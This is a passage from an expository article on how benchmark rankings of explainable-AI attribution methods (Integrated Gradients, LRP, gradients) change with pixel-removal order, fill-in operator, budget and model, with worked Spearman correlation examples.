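Researchers can also remove the least important pixels first and reward methods whose rankings preserve the prediction longest. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) gives an example in which three methods rank differently depending on which pixels are removed first and on what replaces them. One replacement copies content from random training images, and the other uses an image generator to fill in the gap.

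| Fill-in | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
| Training images | Least important | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Image generator | Most important | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Image generator | Least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

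Changing either choice alone moves Integrated Gradients between first and last place, and changing both restores the original order. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the area under one removal curve from the area under the other. They report that this score ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of hiding parts of an image.

Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill-in. They think the ranking looked stable in the earlier test because that test lacked fill-ins that remove a lot of information.

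### Models, datasets and combined rankings

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight methods in 26 test cases, made up of 13 pairings of six image classifiers with four datasets, each tested in both removal orders. They always removed the same share of pixels for every method and ranked the methods by the area under the whole curve, so unequal sizes can't explain the differences.

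To compare the rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation and called a value above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The classifier | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

The rankings were much more stable when the researchers tested one classifier at different stages of its training. They also repeated four cases with ROAD, a technique from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on nearby pixels. Its designers wanted the two removal orders to agree, but none of the correlations between the four cases was strong.

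However, 0.8 is a strict threshold. If one of eight methods drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. The counts therefore show that at least one method often moves several places, not that the rankings have nothing in common.

Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into a score called Meta-Rank:

1. For each pair of methods, find the share of cases, p, in which the first beats the second.
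2. Convert it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Find a score for each method so that the difference between two scores matches their log odds.

If one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, their scores should differ by ln(20/6), or 1.20. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so eight scores usually can't match all 28 differences exactly. A method that beats another in all 26 cases needs special treatment because its log odds are infinite.

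Gradient × input came first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07 and deconvolution, an early method, last with −3.97. Converted back into probabilities, these differences mean that Gradient × input should beat Integrated Gradients in only 56 per cent of cases, but deconvolution in more than 99 per cent. The selection of cases matters too, since five of the 13 pairings use the same set of satellite and aerial images.

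Wickstrøm and colleagues use a simpler summary, the average rank over all 18 settings, where lower is better. With four datasets combined, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so LRP and Kernel SHAP are practically tied. LRP would have come last if the comparison had used only MNIST with the usual settings.

### Why equal budgets don't cancel the operator's effect

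When a tester removes part of an input, some of the change in the prediction comes from the input being unnatural rather than from the lost information. The size of this artefact depends on which parts are missing as well as how much is removed, so it can differ between methods with the same budget and change how they rank. For example, deleting ten scattered words breaks up more phrases than deleting ten consecutive ones, and the difference tends to grow as the tester removes more.

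In this invented example, method A selects scattered words and method B selects whole phrases. Each cell is the sum of the effect of the lost information and the artefact.

| Operator and share removed | Method A | Method B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 10% | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | B |
| Deletion, 50% | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53 | A |
| Replacement, 10% | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.25 + 0.00 = 0.25 | B |
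| Replacement, 50% | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47 | B |

Method B always finds the more informative words. Method A scores better only when the budget is large and the operator is harsh, because its scattered deletions do more incidental damage.

Whether a larger budget makes artefacts worse depends on the test, because a larger explanation means removing more of the input in a comprehensiveness test but less in a sufficiency test. *ICE* works like a sufficiency test, so it removes 90 per cent of the input when the explanation is 10 per cent. In the German results for GPT-2, gradient led only at this size, so the damaged text as well as the choice of words may have contributed to the reversal.

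Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered image was by the distance between the classifier's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Their insertion test starts with a fully filled-in image and restores the most important pixels first. About 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion test's score came from images close to it. Yet on ResNet-50 the insertion test ranked the methods more consistently across fill-ins than the deletion test did, so a stable ranking can be based on unreliable outputs.

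They also found that the common fill-ins that removed more information made the images less natural. Image generators don't solve this, because they can put the information back. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a generator that fills in the removed background may paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead built a fill-in for each classifier, optimised so that the layer before the output receives no signal. It removed more information than other fill-ins while keeping images closer to the training data.

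Artefacts also depend on how the classifier was trained. Blücher and colleagues hid random parts of images and measured how quickly two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture lost confidence in the original label. One version had learned during training to ignore patches of uniform colour, and it stayed confident even when such patches covered much of the image. In the same kind of test, the choice of what replaced the hidden parts caused two and a half times as much variation as the number of pieces the image was divided into, and five times as much as the shape of the pieces.

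Comparing each explanation with random ones of the same size removes part of the artefact, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it removes all of it. The gap of nearly 44 points for Llama-3.2 appeared despite this control. Some of the gap may arise because deletion and replacement test different things, but a random set of scattered tokens also can't reproduce the damage from removing text in a particular pattern.

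Another approach is to remove fewer pixels. In the CIFAR-100 test by Zheng and colleagues, ordinary removal of GradCAM's top pixels had a correlation of −0.81 with the correct order. Removing only a random share of those pixels raised the correlation to −0.20, and the full *F-Fidelity* procedure raised it to 0.60. Every version gave a perfect correlation when the test kept the top pixels and removed others, so the problem was specific to removing the top pixels.

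### Checking whether a ranking is robust

A reader can check a ranking by comparing it across at least two budgets and two operators. Few studies publish enough results for this. *ICE*, for example, varies budget and operator separately. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, is an exception. It tests 14 sizes, from 1/16 to 14/16 of the input, and tests each size twice, once replacing the removed regions with the clip's average and once dropping them.

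For n methods, Spearman's correlation between two rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. Suppose five methods finish in these places:

| Method | Deletion, 10% | Deletion, 50% | Replacement, 10% | Replacement, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
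| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Between the two deletion columns, B and D each move two places, so the sum of d² is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The other comparisons that change one choice at a time work the same way:

| What changes | What stays fixed | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Deletion | 0.6 |
| Budget | Replacement | 0.7 |
| Operator | 10% | 0.9 |
| Operator | 50% | 0.7 |

In this example, the budget affects the order more than the operator does. The operators also agree less at the larger budget, as expected if artefacts grow with the amount removed.

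The correlations don't show which methods changed rank, so the reader also needs to look at the ranks. Method A ranks first and E ranks last in every column, so those two results are robust, but the order of B, C and D is not. The correlation can also be high when the top method changes. If A and B swapped places and nothing else changed, ρ would still be 0.9.

When only a few methods are compared, two rankings can easily agree by chance. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of being identical. With two methods, as in *ICE*, ρ can only be 1 or −1, so the size of the gap between the methods is more informative. Repeating the comparison on random resamples of the texts shows whether sampling error could explain a change in order.

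If a study reports only one budget and one operator, a wide margin is some evidence that the methods would rank the same way under other settings, but it doesn't guarantee it. For LFM2 on French, attention led by 16.4 points when the explanation contained 10 per cent of the tokens and trailed by 2.9 points when it contained 20 per cent.
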